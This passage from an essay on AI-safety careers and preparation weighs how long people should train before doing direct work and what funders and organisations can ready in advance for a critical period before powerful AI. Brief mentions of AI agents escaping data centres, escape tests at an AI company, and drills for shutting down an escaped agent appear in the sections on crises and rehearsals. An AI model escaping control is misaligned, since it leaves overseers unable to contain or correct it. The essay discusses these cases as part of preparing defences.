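A sudden peak therefore favours long training only if people know its date. Five years of training is the best plan for a known peak in year 6, but when the date is uncertain it is slightly worse than no training. Three years is still better than one, but only by 1.3 points, and it carries a one in three chance of achieving nothing.

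She would do much better than under any fixed plan if she could stop training as soon as the peak began. She would then get 24, 40 or 56, depending on the date, for an average of 40. But she would have to recognise the peak and find useful work immediately. Each peak in the example lasts a year, so she would get nothing if either took her a year.

### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is learning on the job. Suppose each year of work teaches her half as much as a year of training, adding 0.25 to her output. The best plan for a gradual rise is then two years of training instead of three. For a peak of unknown date, the case that looks most like real life, this fairly modest amount of learning is enough to reverse the answer, cutting the best plan from three years of training to one, with an average of 35.6 against 31.1.

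Skills can also go out of date, especially in a field where AI keeps taking over tasks. AI agents have already outperformed safety researchers' untested ideas for fixing well-defined alignment problems, so someone who spends three years learning to devise such fixes may find little demand for the skill. Learning to decide which problems are worth solving seems safer, though nobody knows how long that will last.

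The example also limits her to full-time training or full-time work. A real person could study one day a week, or take a job for two years and then go back to university. Mixed plans mean somewhat less output in most years, but they make a person less likely to be completely unavailable during the critical period.

Finally, the value of her work also depends on what other people are doing, which the example leaves out. If a thousand people are training for a peak in year 6 and nobody is ready for one in year 2, the first person to prepare for the earlier date adds far more than the next person to prepare for the later one. So people who agree about AI can still be right to make different choices.

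### Career advice in 2026

People who think the world is already in the midgame give the most urgent advice. They expect the next one to four years to be critical, so they find it absurd to spend six years on a PhD before doing anything useful. They suggest trying many small projects and reconsidering the plan every few months. They also say old failures shouldn't put people off, because a proposal that officials ignored in March 2026 might have interested them by August.

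This makes sense for short projects, since a two-week experiment takes little time even if it usually fails. But someone who changes direction every few months will never finish anything that takes two years. A person can review her plan every quarter without changing it each time, and can decide beforehand what news would justify a change.

*Timelines to what?* uses the example of a master's degree in public policy to show how the right time to stop building capacity can depend on the leverage of early work. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make the student 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two choices are equally good. With a range of possible arrival dates, the degree is only slightly better.

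The result changes again when she counts the importance of decisions instead of the years before AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that 15% of decision importance falls before 2029 and 45% in the following eight years. By studying, she gives up the 15% but gains 40% of the 45%, which is 18%, so the degree is the better choice. Adjusting for leverage changes the two shares to 44% and 43%. She would then give up 44% to gain about 17%, which makes the degree clearly the worse choice.

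On Greenblatt's estimates, the degree stops being worthwhile once early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036. With the essay's threefold figure, the degree would have to roughly double her effectiveness to be worth taking. She can decide against it without knowing whether the right multiplier is two or three, as long as she knows it is well above 1.2.

Todd plans for three timelines. In the first, companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI follows in about 2028 to 2030. In the second, obstacles delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach reaches its limits, and progress may level off for decades. He told 80,000 Hours that the longer a person has, the more useful it is to build skills and try out different kinds of work.

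Todd advises most people to plan for a date slightly later than the shortest timeline. Some people argue that everyone should act as though the shortest timeline were correct, because the world would be least prepared for it, but Todd thinks this overlooks how much more some people could do with more time. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help ten or even a hundred times as much as a new graduate. Todd says the best year is where a person's growing ability crosses the falling leverage of the work.

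This is a useful picture, but the point where the curves cross depends on the units used for each. A person should instead compare the product of her ability and leverage now with what it would be after another year of preparation. If that year would raise her ability by 30% while leverage fell by 20%, waiting would leave her slightly better off, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. Once another year would add only 20% to her ability, she should stop waiting, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. She also has to allow for the chance that the opportunity will disappear.

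Todd made a similar point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, also in May 2026. He said the deadline that matters for a career is when a person can do the most good, which may be a few years before or after powerful AI arrives. He thinks everyone should plan over at least five to ten years. According to him, someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year in about four or five years, so doing this is worthwhile even for someone with only five years to plan for.

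That slightly overstates the benefit of training. Over five years, one year of training and four years of work at 1.2 times her original output produce the equivalent of 4.8 years of work, compared with 5 for someone who worked throughout. She breaks even only at the end of the sixth year. But Todd also says that many people can raise their impact by more than 20%. If a year of training raised her output by 50%, she would break even after three years, so it matters a lot whether a course teaches something she will use.

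In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord defended projects that take even longer. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

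Ord's estimate came before the news of faster research at Anthropic, and some well-informed people would now give a much higher chance of being too late. Even if that chance were one in two, the book would keep half its expected value. The bigger problem, which Ord mentions, is that direct work may have more leverage now. If work today had three times the leverage of later work, a five-year project with a one in five chance of being too late would have to be 3.75 times as valuable as the immediate alternative. Some projects are that valuable, but probably not many.

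Ord also recommends following the daily AI news less closely, whereas the midgame advice is to keep reassessing the situation. Each can be right for different jobs. An adviser in a legislature needs to know what happened this week, but someone founding a research field would mostly find the daily news distracting.

### Whether a newcomer can contribute within a year

Much of the urgent advice assumes that people can become useful quickly. Those who give it say they have watched many clever people who were not geniuses go from knowing very little about AI policy to being a leading expert on some narrow part of it within twelve months.

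A plausible explanation is that many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than two years' head start, and a determined person can read almost everything about some of them in a few months. Someone becoming an expert on reporting rules for AI incidents in 2026 doesn't have to catch up on thirty years of literature, as a newcomer to cancer research does.

But advisers tend to remember the people who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people try to enter the field and 50 become influential within a year. An adviser might meet all 50, since they work in the same offices and attend the same conferences, but only a few of the other 950. Succeeding that fast would then seem common to the adviser, who couldn't work out a newcomer's chances without knowing how many people had tried.

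The people who succeeded may also have started with a lot of relevant experience. Todd told 80,000 Hours about Jess Whittlestone, an Oxford philosophy student who later headed AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Before that, she worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, where she presumably learned a good deal about government. Her story is encouraging for people with unusual backgrounds, but it doesn't show that someone can start from nothing and become useful in a year.

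A proper test would follow everyone who entered a fellowship or started retraining in the same month, including those who dropped out. It would record their previous experience and ask independent judges to assess their contributions after one and three years. It would also have to compare them with similar people who applied but didn't get a place, because a selective fellowship chooses the people most likely to do well anyway.

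"Contribute" can also mean several things. Within a year, a competent accountant could keep an AI safety organisation's books, and an experienced lawyer could help draft a bill. A new graduate might do useful experiments under close supervision, but would be much less likely to set the direction of a research programme. The claim therefore seems right for people who already have a useful profession and for some narrow policy questions, but it is too strong as a general promise to students.

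### Whether later AI labour will dwarf present work

When researchers should stop building capacity and start using it also depends on what their present work will be worth once AI can do most of the research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post with replies written in 2025, contrasts two simple views of this.

On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it:

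progress = human research + AI research

If AI systems will supply 1,000 units of research near the end, a person who raises her contribution from 1 unit to 2 increases the total from 1,001 to 1,002. Training to do the same kind of research later therefore hardly matters, and neither does the research she does now.

On the multiplicative view, AI systems do the research but people still have to direct and judge it:

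progress = human understanding × AI research

In that case, doubling the relevant human understanding from 1 to 2 doubles progress from 1,000 to 2,000. No single researcher could double the whole field's understanding, but even a 1% improvement would add 10 units of progress.

One reply was that human oversight might limit progress, but that the shortage would be of reliable ways to monitor powerful systems, not of people with deep knowledge of the subject. The lack of monitoring methods would probably delay progress for longer, because nobody could safely use powerful systems without them. The reply therefore recommended working on oversight methods, which would help everyone's research and not just one person's. The response was that nobody can scientifically measure the risk of using a given system, and that learning to do so would require the basic research that oversight was supposed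 to replace.

That objection is fair but probably sets too high a standard. A company can compare two ways of using a system without knowing the exact risk of either, for instance by asking whether its safety team is equally worried about both. But the comparison is only as good as the team's understanding, which partly supports the multiplicative side.

The available evidence also leans that way for now. In the July test on two unpublished papers, the scarce skill was judging the work, not engineering. One reader of the 2025 post had noticed the same thing on a smaller scale. This reader found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost have answered unaided, because the models' wrong answers were often convincing and only someone who nearly knew the answer could spot them.

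These views imply different times to stop training. If the multiplicative view is right, the last years matter even more for a person who understands the subject. Suppose, in the illustration with gradually rising weights, AI makes her work ten times as productive in year 6, which raises the last weight from 6 to 60. Five years of training then give 3.5 × 60 = 210, compared with 172.5 for three years and 75 for none. As before, this assumes she knows when that year will come.

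However, people learn to judge research mostly by doing it. On the multiplicative view, a researcher who works on a hard alignment problem for three years is doing direct work and building capacity at the same time, even if nobody uses her results. She has much less need to choose between the two than someone who spends those years on coursework.

If the additive view is right, she should avoid research that AI will soon do better and work on what must be in place before people can use AI labour safely, such as oversight methods and the policies that govern how companies use their systems. The time left for this work shrinks as AI improves, so the illustration with falling weights fits it best. In that illustration, the best plan is at most a year of training.

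Another reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests priorities that make sense on either view. Before crunch time, people should work on what is needed to use AI researchers safely and on problems where AI will do little to speed up progress, such as conceptual questions and policy. They should also look for hard problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones AI can handle. This last kind of work is easy to overlook, and someone who succeeded at it would make later AI labour more useful without having to supervise it.

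### A student

A student has the most to gain from training because she starts with little experience. One first-year student illustrated this with invented numbers. If powerful AI came soon, rushing into technical research would give her 5 units of impact, and taking time to build skills would give her none. If it took longer, rushing would give her 2 units and building skills would give her 50. If both timelines were equally likely, rushing would give her an average of 3.5 units and building skills 25. She would have to be about 91% sure of the short timeline before rushing was better.

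This result depends almost entirely on the 50. With only 10 from the slower route, she should rush if she is more than about 62% sure that powerful AI is coming soon. A student who uses this argument to justify a long degree should therefore ask what the degree will let her do that she couldn't do otherwise, and how many people with the same degree have done it.

Starting late loses a lot of impact in careers where influence grows quickly. One estimate for policy careers is based on twenty years before powerful AI and four promotions, each of which triples a person's yearly impact. If she spends four years at each level, her yearly impact is 1, then 3, 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 484. Starting a year late means one less year at the top level, a loss of 81, or about 17% of the total. With only six years, she would spend four at the first level and two at the second, for a total of 10, and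 starting a year late would lose 3 of those 10.

She can reduce this risk by choosing training that she can interrupt. A course that awards a useful qualification after one year is safer than one that awards nothing until the sixth. Taking a leave of absence also helps. *Timelines to what?* was written by someone who is on four years' leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back. A PhD may be less of a problem than its length suggests if she can publish safety research from the first year, because she would already be doing direct work.

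80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* advises people at this stage to try for an entry-level job or a fellowship first, and to allow one to three years for training if they can't get one. This seems about right, because applying takes little time and a student who gets the job will learn while she works. That learning on the job is why the illustration came out in favour of a single year of training.

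### A mid-career specialist

An experienced engineer, lawyer or biologist usually needs knowledge of AI risk more than general skill. The same guide from 80,000 Hours suggests that people with some experience spend 20 to 200 hours, or at most five weeks of full-time work, reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. If nobody hires them, they can find out which skill or qualification they are missing and get only that.

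The illustration supports a shorter period of training for a specialist. Suppose her output starts at 3 instead of 1, and a year of training still adds 0.5. If the date of the peak is unknown, she averages 57 with no training, 63 with one year and 51 with three. One year is clearly best for her, whereas the novice had a close choice between one year and three, because the specialist loses more by being absent.

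But her first few months of learning may be worth far more than they are in the illustration. A specialist in vaccine manufacturing who knows nothing about AI might be unable to help an AI biodefence project at all until she learns what the systems can do. After that, further courses would probably add little, and she should go back to using her manufacturing expertise.

### Someone already in a key post

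A person who already advises a minister or leads a safety team should mostly stop preparing for a better position and use the one she has. If her output starts at 10 in the illustration, a year of full-time training doesn't raise the total in any of the four cases. She can still learn in the evenings or from colleagues, but leaving for a degree would be hard to justify.

Todd likewise told 80,000 Hours that established people, whose abilities are growing more slowly, can concentrate on short timelines. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research were automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, because the world would have longer to prepare. A person who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have more impact in the 2027 case only if she could reduce the risk there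 by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers and officials could do this if they can start direct work immediately.

Funders are an exception. Forethought thinks that in the shortest timelines there will be too few skilled people and established projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars, so money probably has more leverage when timelines are longer. A grantmaker in a key post might use her own influence now but keep much of the fund for later.

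Even someone who has finished training may be tempted to wait for more power. An official might avoid a fight over AI rules this year because she expects a promotion that would triple her influence. If she can have the fight only once, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that she is promoted and the decision is still open is greater than one in three. If she has a 60% chance of promotion and, independently, the decision has a 50% chance of staying open, the combined chance is 30%, so she should act now.

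## What people and organisations can prepare in advance

People will have to make the important decisions with whatever they have ready at the time. In 2021, Eli Tyre listed what alignment researchers would wish they had prepared if most of their work ended up happening in the last few years before dangerous AI systems arrived. He described the list as a first draft, and parts of it are advice that any busy person could use. But many of the items would be worth having even if most of the work doesn't happen in those years.

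### Getting researchers ready

Tyre began by saying that researchers would need access to the most advanced AI systems, and that companies would have to be willing to build their findings into the systems they deployed. A researcher who discovers how to stop a model from lying can't do much good if nobody at the company answers her for three months. Earning a company's trust takes time, so people should start early whether they expect one crunch time or several. Contacts between companies matter too. Safety researchers at rival laboratories often know each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models.

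He also wanted people to learn beforehand anything they would otherwise have to study during crunch time. In a reply, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested adding public speaking and persuasion. He also proposed an official list of known safety problems, so that when someone claimed a system was safe, people could check the claim against each item. Such a list would take very little work to make and would be useful whenever crunch time came. The main danger is that companies might treat it as complete, when a new kind of system could fail in a way the list doesn't cover.

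Tyre expected researchers to tinker much more once they had capable systems to study, and thought they should practise it. They can now practise on real models, and running an experiment like Chen and colleagues' is both direct work and preparation for crunch time.

By the final stretch, new AI tools might arrive every month, and people tend to use a new tool as if it were the old one. Tyre therefore wanted researchers to get better at learning new tools quickly. One reader suggested that people record their work, even their passing thoughts, so that a future model could search the record for things that would help them, such as a paper they had missed. This is easy to try, but the record would also include anything colleagues had said in confidence.

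### Working hard without breaking down

Tyre suggested that people spend a week or a month each year trying to be as productive as possible, whatever it cost. For example, he thought he might work better if someone was always nearby to talk problems through. This wasn't worth an extra salary in normal times, but it might be in the last year before superintelligence. A trial would show whether it helped, and people might find a few expensive habits worth keeping.

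A month-long trial is a poor guide to a period that lasts a year, because someone can stop exercising and seeing friends for a month and still feel fine. The trials would be most useful if crunch time is short and people recognise it, and of little use if the pressure rises steadily over a decade.

Tyre's advice about rest is better. He warned against working so long that the extra hours do harm, but also against resting only just enough to keep going. The aim is to find the amount of rest that produces the most work. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units a day if she works five days a week, 8 if she works six and 6 if she works seven. Her weekly totals are 50, 48 and 42, so she produces least when she works every day. Research output is hard to measure over a few weeks, but even a rough estimate of the right amount of rest would be useful whatever form crunch time takes, and even if it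 never comes.

He also worried that people might react to the stakes by deceiving themselves about the situation, becoming frantic or sinking into depression. He didn't know how to train for this, but wondered whether meditation might help. Someone replied that armies need medics and officers who can think clearly under fire, and asked whether armies train people to do this or just select those who already can. If armies mostly select, an organisation should decide in advance who will be in charge in an emergency and not assume that everyone will cope.

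Nora Ammann distinguished between crises that last hours, months and years. Someone who stays calm for an afternoon while AI agents are breaking out of a data centre may be bad at keeping a team together for two years. AI companies should prepare for crises that last hours whatever they think about crunch time, since they had several in 2026.

### Drills and agreed rules

Kokotajlo suggested fire drills, in which an organisation spends a day or a week pretending that something dramatic has happened. In his example, DeepMind has just announced a system that passes the Turing test and will demonstrate it in a week. Two journalists want interviews, and the staff have to prepare for an emergency meeting that evening. He also proposed "snap drills", in which people see how much of their next two months' goals they can achieve in a week. He and his colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, had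 discussed holding a drill but never got round to it.

Another reader thought that many groups of two to four people could achieve far more together if they already trusted one another, shared the same goals and knew how to clear up misunderstandings. This is a good reason to run drills with the people who would work together. If two members of a team can't stand each other, finding out during a drill does less harm than finding out during crunch time.

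People also need to agree in advance on who decides when to start, or they might spend much of the available time arguing about whether to begin. One person replied by asking who would declare crunch time, in what circumstances, and whether there would be several levels. A small organisation could let any two of three named people clear everyone's diary for 48 hours, and require a full meeting to extend this. The rule would work for a single crunch time or a series of short openings, and a false alarm would take up only two days.

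The same reader imagined people who would do other work until someone declared crunch time, then switch to AI safety. BioNTech is an encouraging example, because it worked on cancer before helping to develop a Covid vaccine, but it already had scientists, laboratories and a suitable technology. A list of volunteers who had never tried AI safety work would be much less useful.

### Whether drills and plans help

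Covid suggests that rehearsals can find problems without solving them. In 2019, the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It exposed confusion about who was in charge and shortages of protective equipment, and both problems came back in early 2020. That March, the department said the national stockpile held about 1% of the respirators that health workers would need in a full-blown pandemic.

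The results of OpenAI's escape tests during its September 2026 pause were easier to act on, because the company could fix the flaws itself. Officials who find a shortage of masks in a drill need someone to pay for more. A drill should therefore include someone with the authority and money to act on the results.

People can also do well without a rehearsal. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people feared losing grants from its charitable foundation, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had never made a grant before, and that she made about 50 in roughly six weeks. But she had spent years studying AI, which probably helped more than a practice run would have. She had to decide too quickly to look into anything deeply, and felt afterwards that nobody had worked out how the research she was funding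 would prevent an AI takeover.

These cases are weak evidence because nobody knows what would have happened with more or less preparation. A company could run a better test quite easily. It could choose 10 of 20 teams at random to rehearse responding to an AI agent's escape. Three months later, it could give all 20 teams a different surprise incident and time how long each takes to shut the agent down. Until someone runs such a test, the best argument for drills is their low cost.

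### Preparing to spend money on AI labour

Cotra wants funders to keep testing which work AI can do. In the easier of two situations she described, AI has already taken over much of a funder's work by crunch time. Her old employer might then have the equivalent of 1,000 people on its AI team instead of about 45, and its staff would have seen for themselves how useful AI was.

She worries more about the case where AI is superb at mathematics, some safety research and some kinds of manufacturing, but still makes terrible mistakes when assessing grants. The funder's staff would then not see from their own work that they ought to be spending heavily on AI labour in those few fields. Regular tests would help most, but they would have to cover the work that grantees do, because a funder that tested AI only on grantmaking would conclude that it wasn't ready.

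Cotra would like governments to adopt AI more quickly too. She fears that red tape could leave regulators with much worse tools than the companies they regulate. Any organisation doing protective work could have a small team looking for ways to use AI as soon as it becomes good enough. Such a team would be worthwhile even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, since it might still save money.

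She also suggests guarding against a steep rise in the price of AI labour by holding assets that would rise with it, such as shares in Nvidia, though this is more of a gamble. If the price triples, a funder with $100 million in cash can buy only a third as much AI labour as before. If half the money is in shares that also triple, the funder will have $200 million, enough to buy two-thirds as much as before.

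In an extreme version, the funder would buy its own chips, rent them out to businesses in ordinary times and use them for protective work in crunch time. It would still need an agreement to run the latest models on its chips. Either approach could lose money if powerful AI is not near. If the shares fell by 80% and the price of AI labour stayed the same, the funder in the example would lose $40 million. Holding AI shares might also make the funder slower to support rules that hurt AI companies.

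### Stockpiles and other slow work

Protective equipment is the clearest example of the slow work that Cotra thinks people should start early. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving sets out a detailed plan in *The Four Pillars*, partly to prepare for mirror bacteria. These hypothetical bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, and people might have little immunity to them.

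He recommends stockpiling elastomeric respirators, which are tight-fitting reusable masks with replaceable filters. A good one lets through less than one particle in a hundred. If an infected person also wears one that filters exhaled air, fewer than one in 10,000 gets through. This double protection wouldn't apply to bacteria living in soil or dust. People can wear the same mask for about six months without changing the filters, so a stockpile lasts far longer than one of disposable masks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the 540 million disposable respirators in the US stockpile in 2022 would have lasted the country's 50 million essential workers barely ten days.

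Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, but he says one seller charges about $40, which would bring the total to $1.2 billion. His budget therefore depends on much lower prices, which may be possible because some overseas manufacturers claim to make respirators for less than $5. Speed may be a bigger problem, because American agencies bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024 together, and at that rate buying the rest would take another twenty years.

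He also wants a monitoring system that would detect any new pathogen by the time one person in 1,000 had caught it, and thinks this would cost less than $100 million a year. If infections doubled every three days, the world would then have about a month before nearly everyone was infected. That is probably too little time to build a mask factory, so the warning would mainly help countries that already had masks.

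Of the preparations Cotra suggests, the case for respirators depends least on her view of AI. They would be useful in a natural pandemic, and weaker AI systems might help someone make a biological weapon long before AI automates research. Respirators would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably find some other way to kill people.

### What funders had done by late 2026

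Coefficient Giving has moved a long way in the direction Cotra wanted, at least on the speed and size of its funding. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking says its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

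Most of its grants now need approval from only one person besides the investigating grantmaker, compared with the two to four layers Cotra described. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a mathematician to start an institute. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation called Resolution. These are big changes, but a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would be about six times as large as that grant and might need a different process.

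Coefficient Giving also encourages grantees to ask for more money for computing power, and has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years. It doesn't report what share of its money goes on AI labour, a figure Cotra wanted it to track, or mention any investments tied to the price of computing power.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) made stockpiling protective equipment a priority, and the organisation had already funded the group ProEquip to work on stockpiles for people who run critical infrastructure. Such grants are a good sign, but they don't mean that 30 million masks are already in warehouses.

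Other funders are growing too. Four listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, including Coefficient Giving, gave about $490 million in 2025 and were expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, though the bulletin may count some grants twice. The OpenAI Foundation was expected to go from giving nothing to giving $250 million with a staff of two, or $125 million per person. Coefficient Giving, which has 70 staff on this work, would give about $14 million per person. Two employees could make a few very large grants quickly, but would struggle to assess hundreds of small ones.

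### The costs of staying ready

Staying ready for an emergency can wear people out before it comes. Cotra took four months off in late 2024 after eight years of hard work at Open Philanthropy. She blamed isolation more than long hours. Her manager had left, the remaining leaders had less time to argue with her about her plans, and she found it hard to manage the people she hired. This supports the advice about small teams with trust already built. Organisations could also put staff on call in turn, as hospitals do. If four people each took one week in four, someone would always be ready.

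Money can also sit idle for too long. Coefficient Giving argues that resources are worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire people and make plans. If money for ordinary grants became 20% less useful every year, a grant made three years from now would do about half as much good as the same grant today. A funder should then save the money for AI labour only if that labour would make each dollar at least twice as effective as an ordinary grant made then. Cotra's argument implies that it might, but the declining value of grants is a good reason not to save everything.

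Some money goes unspent because nobody has time to give it away. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that for every grantmaker Coefficient Giving doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He added that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers who give out millions of dollars after investigating for a month or two.

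According to the reply, some of these organisations were deliberately looking for other funders, while others had good but not good enough uses for more money, or were waiting for someone to review them. New staff would also spend much of their time working out what was missing and finding people to start it. Alexander's suggestion still seems sensible for organisations that a funder already knows well. Temporary staff could give these organisations more money while permanent staff worked on new projects.

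A false alarm could use up the reserve before the real emergency. Something similar happened to American stocks of protective equipment after the 2009 flu pandemic, which was real but much milder than Covid. According to ISEA's *Safety Equipment Industry Applauds Executive Action to Restructure Strategic National Stockpile*, the government never significantly restored the stocks. ISEA represents companies that sell such equipment and has an interest in saying this, but the shortage in March 2020 makes its claim plausible.

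The best protection against false alarms is to release the money in stages and agree beforehand how to replace it. After three false alarms, a funder that spends 10% of its remaining reserve each time will still have 73% of the original amount, while one that spends half each time will have 12.5%. With small stages, however, a funder may be too slow when the alarm is real. To act faster, it could require independent confirmation for the larger payments but not for the first.

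Preparation can also become an excuse for doing nothing else. This is a particular danger with Tyre's list, because a researcher could spend years improving her sleep and learning new subjects without finishing any research. The simplest answer is to set deadlines for results. For example, an organisation that claims to be preparing should, by next June, have run a drill, tested AI on its own work and fixed at least one problem that it found.

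### Which preparations suit which future

Knowledge, good working habits and protective equipment are the safest choices, because they are useful in at least three of the four cases below. Contacts, drills and quick approvals are nearly as good and mostly cheap. The value of trials of all-out work and investments tied to computing power depends much more on Cotra being right that the critical period will be short and recognisable. If a sudden threshold is coming, most of these preparations will help only when people act on them before it arrives.

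| Preparation | Recognisable start | Gradual rise, with bursts | Sudden threshold | Nothing near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, research skill and good rest | Strong: there will be little time to learn later | Strong: people use them every year | Fair: they help only with work done beforehand | Strong: they help in any career |
| Contacts and access to AI systems | Strong: companies must be willing to use new methods quickly | Strong: short openings favour people whom decision-makers already know | Fair: they may help to prevent the final step | Fair: they help with ordinary regulation |
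| Drills, written plans and rules for declaring an emergency | Strong: a few months is too short to argue about procedure | Strong: people can improve them after each burst | Weak: there may be no time to use them | Fair: they also help with cyberattacks and epidemics |
| Trials of all-out work | Strong: people may need to work this way for months | Fair: they suit a burst but not a decade | Weak: there is no final stretch to work in | Weak: only a few habits are worth keeping |
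| Regular tests of what AI can do | Strong: they show where to spend money | Strong: spending can rise as AI improves | Weak: AI may change too much between tests | Fair: they show where AI saves money |
| Short approval chains | Strong: delays could use up much of the period | Strong: some openings last only weeks | Fair: they get money to early work sooner | Fair: they save time but let through more bad grants |
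| Assets tied to the price of computing power | Strong: AI labour may suddenly become expensive | Fair: funders can buy some labour before prices rise | Weak: money is no use once it is too late | Weak: AI shares may fall |
| Stockpiles of protective equipment | Strong: AI may not be able to speed up factories in time | Strong: weaker systems may already help attackers | Weak: masks won't stop a superintelligence | Strong: natural pandemics will still happen |
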